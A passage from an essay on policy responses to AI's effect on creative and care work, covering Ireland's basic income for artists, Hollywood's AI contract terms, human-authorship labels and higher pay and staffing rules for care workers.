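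Recipients also gained recognition. Jenny Dagg interviewed them for *Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland* (Dagg, 2025), and many told her that the payment made them feel legitimate, as if being an artist were now a proper profession. Established artists felt that their years of effort had meant something. Although recipients were chosen by lottery, they first had to convince the state that they were artists. A payment to every adult wouldn't certify anyone as an artist, so this benefit would probably disappear under the universal scheme Graeber wanted. The lottery also left recipients feeling guilty towards friends who had missed out, and many told nobody outside their close circle about the payment.

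### Whether it paid for itself

The government announced that society got back €1.39 for every euro it spent. The Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* puts the cost at just under €72 million, after subtracting extra tax revenue and savings on welfare payments, and the gains at about €100 million. Almost €80 million of the gains is the improvement in the artists' wellbeing, given a monetary value. Another €16.9 million is what audiences would have paid for the art. Without the wellbeing gains, the return was about 28 cents per euro.

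In the Adam Smith Institute's *That Irish basic income for artists did not work, no*, Tim Worstall argues that the scheme only shows that people enjoy getting free money. He compares the €16.9 million of art with the scheme's €72 million cost and calls it a loss. But the €72 million went from taxpayers to artists, so it is reasonable to count how much good it did the artists. The better criticism is that the estimate doesn't compare artists with other possible recipients. Giving the same money to hard-up care assistants might have improved their wellbeing just as much, and nobody tested that.

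The earnings figures are also doubtful. The department says that recipients earned over €500 a month more from art and about €280 less from other work, which would leave them €220 better off. But its yearly totals show gains of €21.8 million from art and losses of €19.2 million elsewhere, a net gain of only about €36 a month for each recipient over three years.

A similar programme, Creatives Rebuild New York, had less favourable results. It gave 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months with no conditions. Noonan and Woronkowicz (2026), in *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model*, found that recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art than similar applicants who missed out, and 2.4 fewer on other work, but earned less from both. One would expect this of people who love the work and had been doing other jobs only to pay the bills. New York's lottery favoured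 disadvantaged artists, so the comparison relies on matching and is less reliable than Ireland's.

### The scheme that replaced it

Ireland has made the scheme permanent. The new version again pays 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years, but an artist can have it for only three years in every six, according to Hot Press' *New Basic Income for the Arts scheme to kick off* (2026). It excludes amateur and aspiring artists, and more than 10,000 people applied. Baker's *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (2026) reports that the government had selected only 1,247 artists by early December 2026, and the remaining places were waiting on appeals. Of 166 applicants who had appealed against being ruled ineligible, 150 had lost. Some artists will wait until 2027 for their money, according to The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026), and rejected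 applicants complained that the process was maddening and lacked transparency.

Graeber wanted to pay everyone a basic income so that no official had to decide who deserved it. A scheme only for artists still needs officials to judge who counts as one. But paying everyone would cost far more. Ireland has about four million adults, and giving each of them €325 a week would cost roughly €68 billion a year before any savings. In Finland, which ran its own pilot, support for a basic income fell significantly when people heard how it would affect their taxes, according to King's College London's *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists points at how governments could help*.

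### Art in a society of machines

The experiment can't show what would happen if machines did most paid creative work. Its recipients were already artists, and customers still paid for human art. Most recipients used the money to supplement other income, and those with no other income struggled. If commissions disappeared, recipients would lose the extra €500 a month from art, and the €325 a week would have to support them on its own.

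The comparison with the control group also can't show how the payment affects prices. Recipients charged no more for commissions than the control group, but both groups sell to the same clients, so if 2,000 subsidised artists had lowered the going rate, everyone's prices would have fallen together. A scheme that covered all artists might well lower rates, since clients could offer less to people who already had an income. Sanders and Piggott point out that it might also tempt more people to become artists.

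One result bears on a shrinking market. The share of the control group who had done no arts work in the previous six months rose from 6 percent in October 2022 to 13.5 percent two years later, while among recipients it stayed between 4 and 5.5 percent. ChatGPT came out about a month into this period, though rents and a shortage of studios probably mattered more. Whatever the cause, a modest income kept people making art as conditions got worse. The result doesn't show whether they would have continued for ten years if nobody needed their art.

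### Contracts on AI in film and television

Other measures try to keep people doing the work. American screenwriters and actors both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract the writers won, nothing AI produces counts as a writer's work. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated script to fix must tell the writer that AI produced it, and can't use it as a reason to cut the writer's pay or credit. Studios also can't force writers to use AI. The actors' contract requires consent and payment before a studio uses a digital copy of a performer, and producers must notify the union and bargain if they want to use a wholly artificial performer. Video game performers won similar rules on consent in 2025 after a strike of almost a year.

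These contracts treat low pay as a problem of competition and bargaining power. Translators had no such rule, so agencies could pay them less to correct a machine's draft than to translate. With a minimum rate, competition from willing workers or cheap machines can't push pay below that rate. When publishers in the earlier example cut their illustrators from 250 to 100, worker surplus fell from 625,000 to 100,000. If a contract had held the wage at 25,000 instead of 22,000 and publishers had still kept all 100, the surplus would have fallen only to 400,000.

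The screenwriters' terms protect recognition best, since the credit stays with a person. They protect meaning less well, because a writer can get full pay and a credit for months of repairing a machine's plot and still hate the work. The contracts also can't oblige anyone to make films, or stop a new company outside the agreements from making what it likes. Most illustrators couldn't copy the screenwriters, because American competition law can treat freelancers who agree on prices as a cartel.

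### Labels for human work

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. Authors may still use AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling, and the guild mostly relies on their word. The European Union's AI Act instead requires AI companies to mark what their systems generate. Obviously artistic works need only a discreet notice.

Labels are meant to increase demand for human work by helping buyers tell it from machine work. They don't address other explanations for low pay, such as an excess of willing artists or the belief that art is its own reward. The label experiments suggest that buyers would admire human work slightly more but pay about the same for it. A label can therefore protect an artist's recognition without protecting her income, and if labels did raise prices, people would have a reason to fake them. Labels may matter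 more in care. The European rules also require chatbots to make clear that they are machines, which would keep the frightened patient from thinking that her nurse had sent the kind texts.

### Higher pay for care

New Zealand has come closest to treating low pay for care as the result of a mistaken belief. Kristine Bartlett, who had worked in care homes for about twenty years for little more than the minimum wage, went to court arguing that the work paid badly because women did it. The courts agreed that she could compare her pay with what men would get for work needing similar skill and effort, even in other industries. In 2017 the government agreed to a settlement of about NZ$2 billion over five years for 55,000 care workers. In 2025 a later government changed the law and cancelled 33 similar claims, so this kind of remedy depends heavily on who is in power.

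Economists who blame low pay on employers' power could support the same pay rise. In the invented town, the only hospital left a post empty because hiring one more nurse at £33,000 meant giving 80 others a rise. If the law already set everyone's pay at £33,000, the extra nurse would cost only her own salary and the hospital would hire her. If competition alone kept pay down, a rise would attract more applicants than there were posts, and a fixed budget would pay for fewer carers.

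A pay rise directly protects income. It may add a little respect, since Enke found that people think somewhat better of well-paid work, but it doesn't improve the job itself and could even make it worse. Wages for Housework, a 1970s campaign, sought to pay women for caring at home. The French socialist André Gorz feared that paying for care would turn it into a list of tasks with time limits, and one of Graeber's friends thought this had since happened to nursing and teaching. Leslie answered that everyone cares for somebody, if only themselves, so the state might as well pay everyone and let them choose whom to look after.

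Higher pay also makes a machine look cheaper, though AI tutors already cost so little that no plausible change in pay would affect the comparison. Staffing rules protect caring work more directly. The nurse who had two minutes for the frightened woman was caring for eight patients. Since 2004 California has limited how many patients a hospital can assign to each nurse, and the limit on an ordinary ward is now five.
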